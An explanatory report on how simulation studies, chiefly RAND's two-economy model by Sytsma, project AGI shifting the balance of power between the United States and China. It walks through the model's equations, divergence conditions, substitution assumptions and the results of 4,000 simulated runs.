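# How AGI could change the balance of power between states: what simulation studies project and which assumptions decide it

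## What the studies measure and the kinds of simulation they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do all or nearly all the work that humans can do. Researchers ask how the balance of power between states would change if one state or bloc had AGI before its rivals or used it more widely. They have no past case to examine, so they use simulations, which include economic models, written scenarios, game theory, and exercises in which people play government officials. Much of this work comes from RAND, an American research organisation known for its studies of defence policy. RAND's programme on the subject began in December 2023, according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. The rivals in most of these studies are the United States and China.

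### Relative power and three ways to measure it

If two economies each produce 100 units a year, and the first grows by 10 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent, they will produce 259 and 148 units after ten years. If its population holds steady, the second country will be 48 per cent richer per head, which is a large gain for a rich country over a decade. But its share of the two countries' combined output will have fallen from 50 per cent to 36, and after twenty years it will be 25 per cent. The balance of power depends on this relative change, so the second country becomes weaker relative to the first even though it is richer in absolute terms.

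Much of the economic work on AGI measures only absolute growth. A RAND growth model, for example, compares an economy that embraces autonomous AI agents with one that restricts AI to the role of a tool. In the model, the first economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045. This result doesn't show how the balance between two countries would change, because if both gained the same extra growth, the ratio of their incomes would stay the same.

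To measure relative power, researchers must also decide what to count. The Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars and states, defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence. Its codebook, *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), distinguishes power from material capabilities. Researchers count resources because influence is hard to observe.

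The simplest measure of a state's power is total GDP, the value of everything its economy produces in a year. It ranks a huge poor country level with a small rich one if their output is equal, although the poor country must spend most of that output feeding, housing and governing its own people. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore calls gross indicators misleading in *The Power of Nations* (2018) and proposes measuring net resources, a state's assets minus its liabilities. As a rough proxy, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head to account for both size and efficiency.

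Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives the Composite Index of National Capability for every state from 1816 to 2022. The index is the average of a state's shares of six totals for the international system: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

These measures can give different answers about which state is ahead. Suppose the world has only two states. State A is a populous, middle-income country, and State B has a quarter as many people but more than three times the income per head. State A has 80 per cent of the world's population, 75 per cent of its city dwellers, 90 per cent of its steel, 60 per cent of its energy use and 60 per cent of its soldiers, but only 25 per cent of its military spending. The average of those six shares is 65 per cent.

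| Invented example | State A | State B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 million | 250 million | |
| GDP per head | $20,000 | $64,000 | |
| Total GDP | $20 trillion | $16 trillion | A, by 1.25 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per head (A = 1) | 1 | 2.56 | B, by 2.56 to 1 |
| Composite index | 0.65 | 0.35 | A, by 1.86 to 1 |

Suppose AGI doubles B's output while A's stays the same. Whether B then leads, and by how much, depends on the measure. On total GDP, B overtakes A and leads by 1.6 to 1. On Beckley's proxy, B's score quadruples because both factors double, and B leads by more than ten to one. The composite index hardly changes. Even if B also doubles its energy use and military spending, its score rises only from 0.35 to 0.40, and A remains the stronger state.

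The index is slow to respond because Correlates of War chose indicators that had roughly the same meaning in 1816 as today, so it includes steel but not computing. It also leaves out geography, because its effect depends on who the neighbour is, and the quality of political institutions, which the project treats as affecting how well a state uses its capabilities. Because the index averages six shares, it is also sensitive to any single component. Correlates of War once cut Russia's score for 2000 from 0.11 to 0.05 to correct a typing error in the number of soldiers. The Pardee Institute at the University of Denver publishes indices that add nuclear weapons, technology, diplomatic networks and alliances. These are probably closer to what most people mean by power, but they require more judgements about what to include.

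The most explicit simulation of an AGI rivalry uses a narrower measure than any of these. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tracks the gap in income per head between a leading and a following economy, and treats a hundred-fold gap as an extreme outcome. At that gap, if the follower had four times the leader's population, as A has four times B's, the leader would have 25 times the follower's total GDP and 2,500 times its score on Beckley's proxy. In a companion post with the same title, RAND cautions that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power, and leaves out third countries and alliances.

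Beckley's point about liabilities applies to AI as well. In a paper of July 2026, RAND researchers argue that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Sytsma's model leaves out this harm. It includes no misuse or loss of control, and it assumes that AI systems work reliably once a country deploys them. The income gaps it produces are therefore gross figures, and a leading country that rushed out unreliable systems would have a smaller advantage than they suggest.

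### AGI, early leads and dominance

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors imposed no definition, but they found that most contributors used similar elements: performance at or above human level on valuable tasks, a general range of tasks, and some autonomy. Mitre and Predd require human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses much the same wording. RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which AGI can perform any intellectual task that humans can.

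Whether AI can do "a wide variety" of tasks or "all" of them makes a large difference in an economic model. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks in an economy and people must do the rest, the supply of people still limits how much the economy can produce, however good the AI becomes. If AI does everything, that limit disappears and output can grow with the stock of machines. Sytsma makes the stronger assumption. In his main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a producer can exchange one for the other at a fixed rate without diminishing returns. He presents this assumption as a limiting case and supports it by citing the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who define AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform. A system that met only the looser definitions, or that could do all intellectual work but no physical work, would not satisfy the assumption.

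These studies use "first-mover advantage" to mean a temporary head start, without implying that the lead will last or grow. Sytsma's definition covers a lead in AI capability, in deployment or in the infrastructure that runs AI systems.

A decisive strategic advantage is a far stronger idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to allow "complete world domination". An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the lead required depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy rivals, since a dominant actor has to be able to rule them and be safe from attack itself. Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" is a separate,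 purely economic concept. It means a lead that widens through economic feedback faster than the follower can close it. He treats it as a capacity for dominance that a government might choose not to use.

Some writers in this literature expect AGI to spread as earlier technologies did, with the leader's margin shrinking as rivals imitate, invest, hire away engineers and buy equipment. They disagree mainly about how long this will take. Others expect that a lead in AGI, unlike a lead in earlier technologies, will help to produce a larger lead. Better AI may speed up AI research, or the income from AI may pay for more computing hardware than a poorer rival can afford.

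The result depends heavily on the rule for how a lead changes over time. A 30 per cent lead that halves every five years falls below 2 per cent after twenty years, and it then matters little who was first. If the same lead doubles every five years instead, it reaches 480 per cent over the same period, which puts the leader almost six times as far along as the follower.

The disagreement is about whether a lead reinforces itself more than imitation reduces it, which is a separate question from whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual. Sytsma cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could emerge even under gradual, continuous progress. Sytsma also cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that a difference in growth rates could produce dominance through economic scale alone. Slow progress can leave states further apart than fast progress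 if the leader's gains compound in the first case and spread to other states in the second.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A state could therefore take the risks of racing because of a belief that later turns out to be wrong.

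### Four kinds of study

An economic simulation starts with equations for how quantities such as technology, hardware and income change over time. The researcher gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from each range, runs the equations forward and records the result. Repeating this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, shows which combinations of inputs produce which outcomes. Sytsma (2025) tested automation policies against thousands of possible futures in *Managing AI's Economic Future* before studying the contest between two economies.

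Such a model is good at showing that an outcome can follow from stated assumptions, and at finding the assumption that matters most. The share of runs that end a certain way is a weaker result, because it depends on the range of inputs the researcher chooses. For example, if an economy pulls far ahead of its rival whenever some input exceeds 5, this will happen in half the runs when the input is drawn evenly from 0 to 10, and in three quarters of them when it is drawn evenly from 0 to 20.

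Written scenarios describe a future in prose rather than equations. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight of them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors, 2025) follows a single storyline in detail, then splits it into two endings. A scenario can include things that are hard to put into equations, such as a leader's nerve or a theft of secrets, and writing it down exposes steps that do not fit together. But each added step makes the story less likely to happen as told. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy but still described their story as one of many possible futures. They placed it near their mode, the single most likely course, and their median date for AGI was somewhat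 later than the date in the story.

The CNAS study also presents its reasoning in prose, but organizes it by phase instead of as a story. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and follows the choices of Washington and Beijing through four phases, from neither having AGI to both having it. It describes its method as "informed speculation".

Game-theoretic models reduce the rivalry to players, options and payoffs. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. In a version with two states, each chooses to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival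 does, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, a state whose rival holds back does better to hold back as well, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The reward for racing alone represents the value of moving first. Game theory can show what sensible players would do given this value, but it can't be used to estimate the value itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot dilemma of this type between the United States and China, then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and accumulating risks to everyone.

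In the fourth kind of study, people make the choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one set of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute crisis for American security and work out a response under the guidance of a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. These games bring out confusions and disagreements that an equation would not contain, and they show which options experienced people choose under pressure. However, the organisers write the crisis, so the players' decisions are not evidence of what AGI will be able to do. American participants' choices are also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would decide.

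These studies are most useful for working out what would have to be true for AGI to make one state dominant. They don't forecast how likely that is, and readers can't infer it from counts of runs, scenarios or players. Sytsma says explicitly that he is not offering his results as quantitative forecasts.

| Study | Method | Actors modelled | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma (2026) | Economic simulation | Two economies or blocs, a leader and a follower | Gap in income per head |
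| Pavel and colleagues (2025) | Eight written scenarios | The United States, other states and AGI developers | Geopolitical order in each scenario |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) | One written scenario with two endings | AI companies and governments in the United States and China | Dated course of AI capabilities and political decisions |
| CNAS (2026) | Qualitative analysis in four phases | The United States and China | Gains and losses of geopolitical power |
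| Root (2026) | Game theory | The United States and China | Equilibrium strategies and payoffs |
| Predd and colleagues (2025) | Games with human players | Participants advising the US government | Diagnoses of the crisis and policy advice |

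## RAND's two-economy model, equation by equation

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, AI use, the hardware that runs AI, and income per head. The leader gets a head start of three months to two years. Sytsma then uses the model to examine whether the gaps close or widen after the head start ends.

### From AI workers to income per head

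Each economy makes a single good from capital and labour. Sytsma uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook form, in which each input's share of income stays fixed:

Y = K^α × (X × L)^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, X is the quality of the economy's technology, and L is effective labour. Sytsma sets α at 0.3, so 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more effective labour raises it by about 0.7 per cent.

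AI enters through effective labour:

L = H + ηA

H is the number of human workers, A is the number of AI agents, and η is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to. The plus sign expresses the assumption that agents and humans are perfect substitutes. An economy with 10 million workers and 50 million agents, each equivalent to two workers, has the equivalent of 110 million workers. Adding 10 million agents always adds the equivalent of 20 million workers, however few humans there are. Tractors don't behave like this, because a farm with more tractors than drivers gains nothing from another tractor. The assumption fits what *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) calls the agent scenario, in which AI systems do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves.

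Sytsma then divides by population and takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. If the leader is twice as rich as the follower, the log gap is 0.69, and if it is 100 times as rich, the log gap is 4.61. Writing Δ for the leader's log value minus the follower's, the income gap is

Δy = α·Δk + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

where Δk is the gap in capital per head, Δx the gap in technology quality, and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning effective labour per person. When a log gap doubles, the ratio behind it is squared. A log gap that goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2 to 4 takes the leader from 1.6 times the follower's income to 2.7, 7.4 and 55 times. Gaps that look tame in the equations can therefore become enormous in money.

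Δy is a gap per head, so comparing total output also requires the ratio of the two populations. Sytsma omits this ratio in a footnote about the hundred-fold gap, where he calculates that a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year. That is right if the populations are equal, but if the follower has four times as many people, the leader would spend two and a half times the follower's GDP.

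### Three equations for three gaps

The core of the model is a set of rules for how the gaps in technology (Δx), deployment (Δz) and hardware (Δh) change from year to year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Coefficient | What it represents |
|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware |
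| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if imitation dominates, positive if better AI speeds up AI research |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap shrinks, through market saturation, licensing and imitation |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap shrinks, as the follower invests and finds other suppliers |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider use of AI improves the technology |
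| ρ | How much better technology widens use, by making AI cheaper and more reliable |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back |
| μ | How much an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware lead |

The head-start terms apply at full strength for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. If φ is 0.5 and nothing else happens, the leader's technology is about 65 per cent better than the follower's after one year. The λ coefficients are easiest to read as half-lives. With λx at −0.14, imitation alone would halve the technology gap in about five years.

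In the technology equation, learning depends on the AI systems that a country runs, so Sytsma uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. But both gaps are per head, whereas a developer presumably learns from total use, so the model would understate the experience generated by a follower with four times the leader's population.

Sytsma also leaves out any direct effect of hardware on technology, even though companies use computing hardware to train better models as well as to run existing ones. He says such effects are important in principle but hard to separate from the ones he includes. Leaving them out probably understates the value of a hardware lead.

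The hardware constraint binds when Δz, the leader's advantage in using AI, is larger than Δh, its advantage in hardware. Because this rule compares gaps, it can't show whether either country has enough chips. The constraint doesn't bind when both countries are equally short of chips, since the gaps are then zero, yet it binds even when both have plenty if the leader's firms adopt AI faster.

### Fast or slow capital, slack or binding hardware

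The remaining piece is ordinary capital. Under fast adjustment, firms in each economy immediately build up as much of it as their productivity justifies. If capital costs the same in both economies, the capital gap equals the productivity gap, and the income equation reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. Sytsma treats equal costs as a reference point and doesn't claim that hostile blocs would share a capital market.

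Under slow adjustment, each economy builds capital out of savings, and the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate at which old capital wears out:

Change in Δk = δ·(Δy − Δk)

If the leader suddenly and permanently becomes 65 per cent more productive, with fast capital it is immediately 65 per cent richer. With slow capital it is only 42 per cent richer at first, because it still has the factories and offices of a less productive economy. If capital wears out at 10 per cent a year, the remaining gap to 65 per cent halves about every ten years.

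Combining the two kinds of capital with the two states of the hardware constraint gives four cases.

| | Hardware slack | Hardware binding |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Case 1: income follows technology and deployment at once | Case 2: income follows technology and hardware at once |
| Slow capital | Case 3: as Case 1, with a delay | Case 4: as Case 2, with a delay |

The speed of capital is fixed for each run, but an economy can move between slack and binding hardware as its gaps change.

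### When a lead grows by itself

Once the head starts have faded, how the gaps between the two economies change depends only on the size of the existing gaps. Sytsma finds three ways a small gap can grow.

The simplest case is a positive λx. A technology gap then widens by itself, and the links from deployment and hardware can only add to it. People usually call this an intelligence explosion. Sytsma associates it with breaking the condition that λx + λz must be negative, but the model diverges even while that condition holds. For example, with λx at 0.05 and λz at −0.2, the sum is −0.15 and the gap still grows.

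A lead can also grow when λx is negative and rivals do catch up on technology. With slack hardware, the condition for this deployment flywheel is

βρ > λx·λz

Suppose the technology gap is 1. This gap widens the deployment gap at the rate ρ, while saturation and imitation erode the deployment gap at the rate |λz|, so the technology gap can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. By the same reasoning, that deployment gap can sustain a technology gap β/|λx| times its own size. If the product of the two fractions is more than 1, the resulting technology gap is larger than the original, and both gaps grow.

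When hardware binds, firms' wish to use more AI no longer matters, so ρ drops out. What counts is how quickly the leader can turn its higher income into more hardware. The condition for this reinvestment loop is

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

The μ on the right appears because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. The strength of the bottleneck, τ, doesn't appear in the condition. It affects how closely deployment plans follow the available hardware, but once the constraint binds, a severe bottleneck is no more equalising than a mild one. The value of an AI agent, η, appears in neither condition, so whether the gaps grow doesn't depend on whether an agent is worth one person or sixteen.

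Slow capital does not change these thresholds. In Case 3, capital responds to the technology and deployment gaps but does not affect them, so it can delay the income gap without stopping its causes. Case 4 is less obvious, because income pays for hardware and slow capital holds income down. Sytsma writes its stability conditions as a cubic polynomial, whose last coefficient contains the same comparison of βμ with λx(λh + μ) as Case 2. If the technology gap shrinks when left alone, this comparison decides the outcome in both cases.

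Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for cases where these conditions make the two economies diverge. The term can apply while the economies are still almost level, but it doesn't apply to a leader whose lead is shrinking, however large that lead is. The size of the head start affects only the timing. If the log gap doubles every five years, then with half the head start it reaches any given size five years later.

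Sytsma's verbal definition is more demanding than his mathematical one because it requires that the follower have no feasible policy that would restore the balance in a useful time. The mathematical test doesn't check this, and even a gap that takes decades to double passes it. He is also inconsistent about whether falling behind is permanent. His preface describes it as essentially permanent, while his conclusion allows that regimes can shift and that followers can contest the advantage. In his companion post, he uses the term even more narrowly, for runs that reach a hundred-fold income gap and are still diverging.

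### Four example economies

Sytsma illustrates the mechanisms with example economies. He mentions five in the text but lists four in the table. In each, the leader has a head start of 0.5 in technology, deployment and hardware for six months, and capital adjusts fast. The last two columns show how long the log gaps eventually take to double or halve. These figures were calculated by putting Sytsma's coefficients into his equations and are not his own.

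| Economy | λx | λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | If hardware is slack | If hardware binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Halve in 4 years | Halve in 3 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Double in 5 years | Double in 3.5 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Double in 1 year | Double in 4.5 years |
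| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Double in 5 years | Halve in 32 years |

The scaling wall represents a world in which AI progress stalls and followers catch up quickly. The flywheel economy shows that a lead can keep growing even when all three gaps would halve in about three and a half years without feedback. This requires very strong feedback, with β and ρ close to the top of the range that Sytsma considers. The intelligence-explosion economy uses a μ of 0.15, above the maximum of 0.1 in his main simulations.

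The stable-gap economy is the most instructive, because the hardware constraint decides its fate. Its rates can be worked out by hand. (This arithmetic, too, is an addition to Sytsma's report.) With slack hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is 0.0225, so the flywheel condition holds easily. When the two gaps grow together at a common rate g, the equations require that

(g + 0.15) × (g + 0.15) = 0.08

The square root of 0.08 is 0.283, so g is 0.133, or 13.3 per cent a year. Dividing 0.693, the logarithm of 2, by 0.133 gives a doubling time of 5.2 years. With binding hardware, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the reinvestment condition fails. The equation becomes

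(g + 0.15) × (g + 0.10) = 0.01

and the larger of its two solutions is −0.022. The gap shrinks by about 2 per cent a year and takes 32 years to halve.

A six-month head start leaves the leader with log gaps of about 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware, which makes it about 1.65 times as rich as the follower. If hardware stayed slack, the leader would be 100 times as rich after about 16 years and about 1,500 times as rich after 20. If hardware binds throughout, the ratio falls to about 1.43 after 20 years.

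In this economy, hardware becomes the limiting factor almost immediately. Starting from equal gaps, the deployment gap grows by 25 per cent a year (0.4 minus 0.15), while the hardware gap shrinks by 5 per cent (2 × 0.05, minus 0.15). The hardware limit therefore protects the follower from the growing deployment gap. This result depends heavily on the rule about gaps described above, which is a concern because the rule ignores how many chips either side has.

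This protection is also fairly weak, because the gap would grow even with binding hardware if μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065. Sytsma varied the key coefficients of each example by 20 per cent in either direction and found that the type of outcome almost never changed. Yet several changes of that size together can turn the stable gap into a growing one. With λx at −0.12, β at 0.24 and μ at 0.06, the log gap doubles every 43 years. Over a 20-year run this would still look much like a stable gap, although it meets the formal test for a decisive economic advantage.

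With the same numbers, slow capital makes little difference. If capital wears out at 10 per cent a year in the stable-gap economy with slack hardware, the log income gap is about 80 per cent as large, once growth has settled down, as it would be with fast capital. That gap grows at 13 per cent a year, so the leader reaches any given income ratio less than two years later.

Sytsma's runs give the leader a zero or positive head start in everything, so they never simulate a split lead, where each country is ahead in something different. Suppose one country has technology 35 per cent better than its rival's, but the rival deploys AI so widely that it has 65 per cent more effective labour per head. With the stable-gap coefficients and slack hardware, the rival pulls ahead and is about two and a half times as rich after 20 years. This happens because an unstable system magnifies the lead of whichever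 country is ahead on the right combination of gaps, which may not be the country with better technology. The case is relevant to Sytsma's remark, in the companion post, that China's capacity for deployment and construction offers routes to an advantage without the best models.

### How much depends on perfect substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. In an appendix, Sytsma replaces the sum of people and AI agents with a formula that allows other elasticities. He concludes that imperfect substitution changes the size and timing of the income gap but does not rule out divergence, because diminishing returns fade as AI comes to dominate production.

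This holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose the leader has AI agents worth 100 workers for every person, and the follower has agents worth 10. With perfect substitution, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour per head. Sytsma's formula gives 7.0 times with an elasticity of 2, but only 1.09 times with an elasticity of 0.5, because human labour then limits the total. The difference in AI then matters less as both countries use more of it.

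Sytsma therefore doesn't need to assume perfect substitution, but he does need an elasticity of substitution above 1. Growth theory has a similar threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reviews models of automation and notes that an economy can grow indefinitely by accumulating capital alone if the elasticity between capital and labour exceeds some value above 1. If the elasticity is 1 or below, the economy also needs technology that makes labour more productive.

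The case for an elasticity below 1 rests on how tasks combine. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of essential tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within any one task, but no amount of one task makes up for the lack of another. Even if output were unlimited in every task but one, that task would still limit the economy's total output.

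Jones and Tonetti fit the model to data on American industries and run it forward in two versions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it relies on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industry automated and when, a step they call heroic. Their broader conclusion is less sensitive to such details. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

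This is consistent with Sytsma's model if AGI does every task, as he assumes. But while people must still do some essential tasks, a lead in AI should produce a much smaller lead in income than his equations imply. That could reverse if one country automated the last of those tasks a few years before its rival. The rival's income would still be limited by the tasks its people had to do, so a small difference in technology could produce a very large gap in income.

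*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that physical capital becomes the bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential to production. This supports Sytsma's decision to give hardware its own equation.

### Linear catch-up and the size of the final gap

Sytsma's equations are linear, so if the gap doubles, the forces widening it and the forces closing it both double. Their relative strength never changes, so a system that diverges at a small gap diverges forever. In a footnote, he concedes that a follower's catch-up might grow faster than the gap. Fewer combinations of coefficients would then diverge, and in those that did, the gap would eventually level off at a size he expects to be very large but finite.

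The size of the gap between leader and follower depends on how the follower catches up. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two rules that economists have used for the spread of technology between countries. Under a rule proposed by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in 1966, the boost to the follower's growth is proportional to the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's, minus 1, so the boost increases without limit as the follower falls further behind. Under the logistic rule, the boost is proportional to 1 minus the ratio of the follower's technology to the leader's, so it can never exceed a fixed maximum.

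The two rules behave similarly when the countries' technology levels are close, but lead to opposite results when the gap is large. Suppose the leader's own research makes its technology grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the follower's, and the catch-up coefficient is 2 per cent. Under the Nelson-Phelps rule, the gap stops widening once the leader's technology level is 2.5 times the follower's. Under the logistic rule, catch-up never adds more than 2 points a year to the follower's growth, so the follower keeps falling further behind.

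Sytsma's linear rule lies between them, because catch-up keeps strengthening as the gap grows, but more slowly than under Nelson-Phelps. Replacing it can greatly change the result. Suppose AI self-improvement adds 10 per cent to the log technology gap each year, and the follower catches up by the Nelson-Phelps rule with the same 2 per cent coefficient. The lead still grows near parity, as it would in Sytsma's model, but it stops growing when the leader is about 14 times ahead. With a catch-up coefficient of 1 per cent, it would stop at 37 times. Both leads are huge, but well short of a hundred-fold.

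The choice of rule is partly empirical. Benhabib and Spiegel tested both rules on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic rule, under which countries can fall behind permanently. They estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity, and 22 of those did fall further behind. But the threshold in 1960 was an average of only 1.78 years of schooling. By 1995 it had risen to 1.95 years, and just four countries were below it. The result shows that permanent divergence is possible, but it gives little reason to expect it for a country with its own AI industry, unless AI has a much higher threshold of its own, perhaps in computing hardware.

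Other models of the AI race use a rule that favours the follower more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how long an agreement to restrain AI development could hold, assumes that the follower closes a fixed fraction of the absolute capability gap each month while also doing its own research. In terms of the follower's growth rate, this is equivalent to the Nelson-Phelps rule, so the follower catches up quickly when the proportional gap is large.

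### Trade, savings, allies and accidents

The model has only one good, so the two economies have little reason to trade. If AI made some goods very cheap in the leading country, the follower could import them, raising its real income even if its own AI were poor. Sytsma accepts that trade could benefit both sides but adds that cheap imports might weaken the follower's incentive to develop its own AI. Trade could therefore narrow the gap in living standards while widening the gap in technology, which may matter more for the balance of power.

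Sytsma also assumes that both economies save the same share of their income. In the slow-capital version, a follower that saved twice the leader's share would eventually be about a third richer than the model predicts at any given productivity gap. But this one-off gain in income level would not change the conditions under which the two economies diverge.

The model omits alliances, which could change the conditions. A follower that could buy chips from third countries would close the hardware gap faster, making λh more negative, and followers that pooled their research would likewise make λx more negative. The leader could also recruit allies, so omitting alliances doesn't obviously bias the results in either direction.

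AI accidents, which the model also leaves out, would reduce the leader's advantage, but a single accident, even a severe one, would only delay the growth of an unstable gap by a few years. Accidents would return the leader to the converging side only if they changed the coefficients, for instance by making firms and governments so cautious that better AI no longer led to much wider use. The model would represent that caution as a lower ρ, which could stop a deployment flywheel but not a reinvestment loop, whose condition doesn't contain ρ.

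## What RAND's 4,000 simulated runs show and how far the sampling decides it

Nobody has measured most of the coefficients in Sytsma's equations, and some describe processes that don't exist yet. Sytsma therefore draws values for the uncertain ones at random from wide ranges and runs 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In about half of the runs, the leader ends up at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower. That share depends mainly on the range he chose for λx, the coefficient that makes a technology gap shrink or widen by itself.

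### Eight settings of 500 runs

Sytsma combines four lengths of head start (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) with fast and slow capital adjustment, which makes eight settings. His published counts imply 500 runs in each. He draws each coefficient uniformly, so every value in its range is equally likely. He also draws the coefficients independently, so a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more likely.

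| Input | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of research knowledge at the low end, estimates of automated AI research at the high end |
| λz, decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh, decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, from income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP |
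| β and ρ, learning by doing and its counterpart | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ, the head starts | 0 to 1 | Wide enough to include extreme cases |

Sytsma chose wide ranges for β and ρ to avoid ruling anything out, but they are still assumptions. At the average β of 0.5, a leader with 2.7 times the follower's effective labour per head improves its technology by about 65 per cent a year relative to the follower, through experience alone.

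The head starts are also larger than their length in months suggests. If the leader's advantages in technology, deployment and hardware each grow at the middle value of 0.5 a year for 24 months, it has a log gap of 1 in each before any feedback. With fast capital, this makes it 7.4 times as rich as the follower. A 3-month head start at the same values makes it 1.3 times as rich. The 24-month runs therefore begin their feedback phase with a gap that would be extraordinary between two rival powers today.

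### How the runs end

| Head start | Capital | Converge (%) | Diverge but stay below 100-fold (%) | Reach 100-fold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
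| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

Across all eight settings, 844 runs (21 per cent) converge, 1,132 (28 per cent) diverge without reaching the threshold, and 2,024 (51 per cent) reach it.

About a fifth of the runs converge in every setting, because convergence depends only on the coefficients, which Sytsma draws from the same ranges each time. With 500 runs per setting, chance alone typically moves the share that converges by about two percentage points, which is enough to explain the spread from 20.0 to 23.6 per cent.

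The head start does affect how far a diverging run gets in 20 years. With a 3-month head start and slow capital, 51 per cent of the diverging runs reach the hundred-fold gap, compared with 79 per cent with a 24-month head start and fast capital. Some smaller differences in the table mean little. With slow capital, the shares for 6-month and 12-month head starts are 44.8 and 45.6 per cent, a difference well within the noise.

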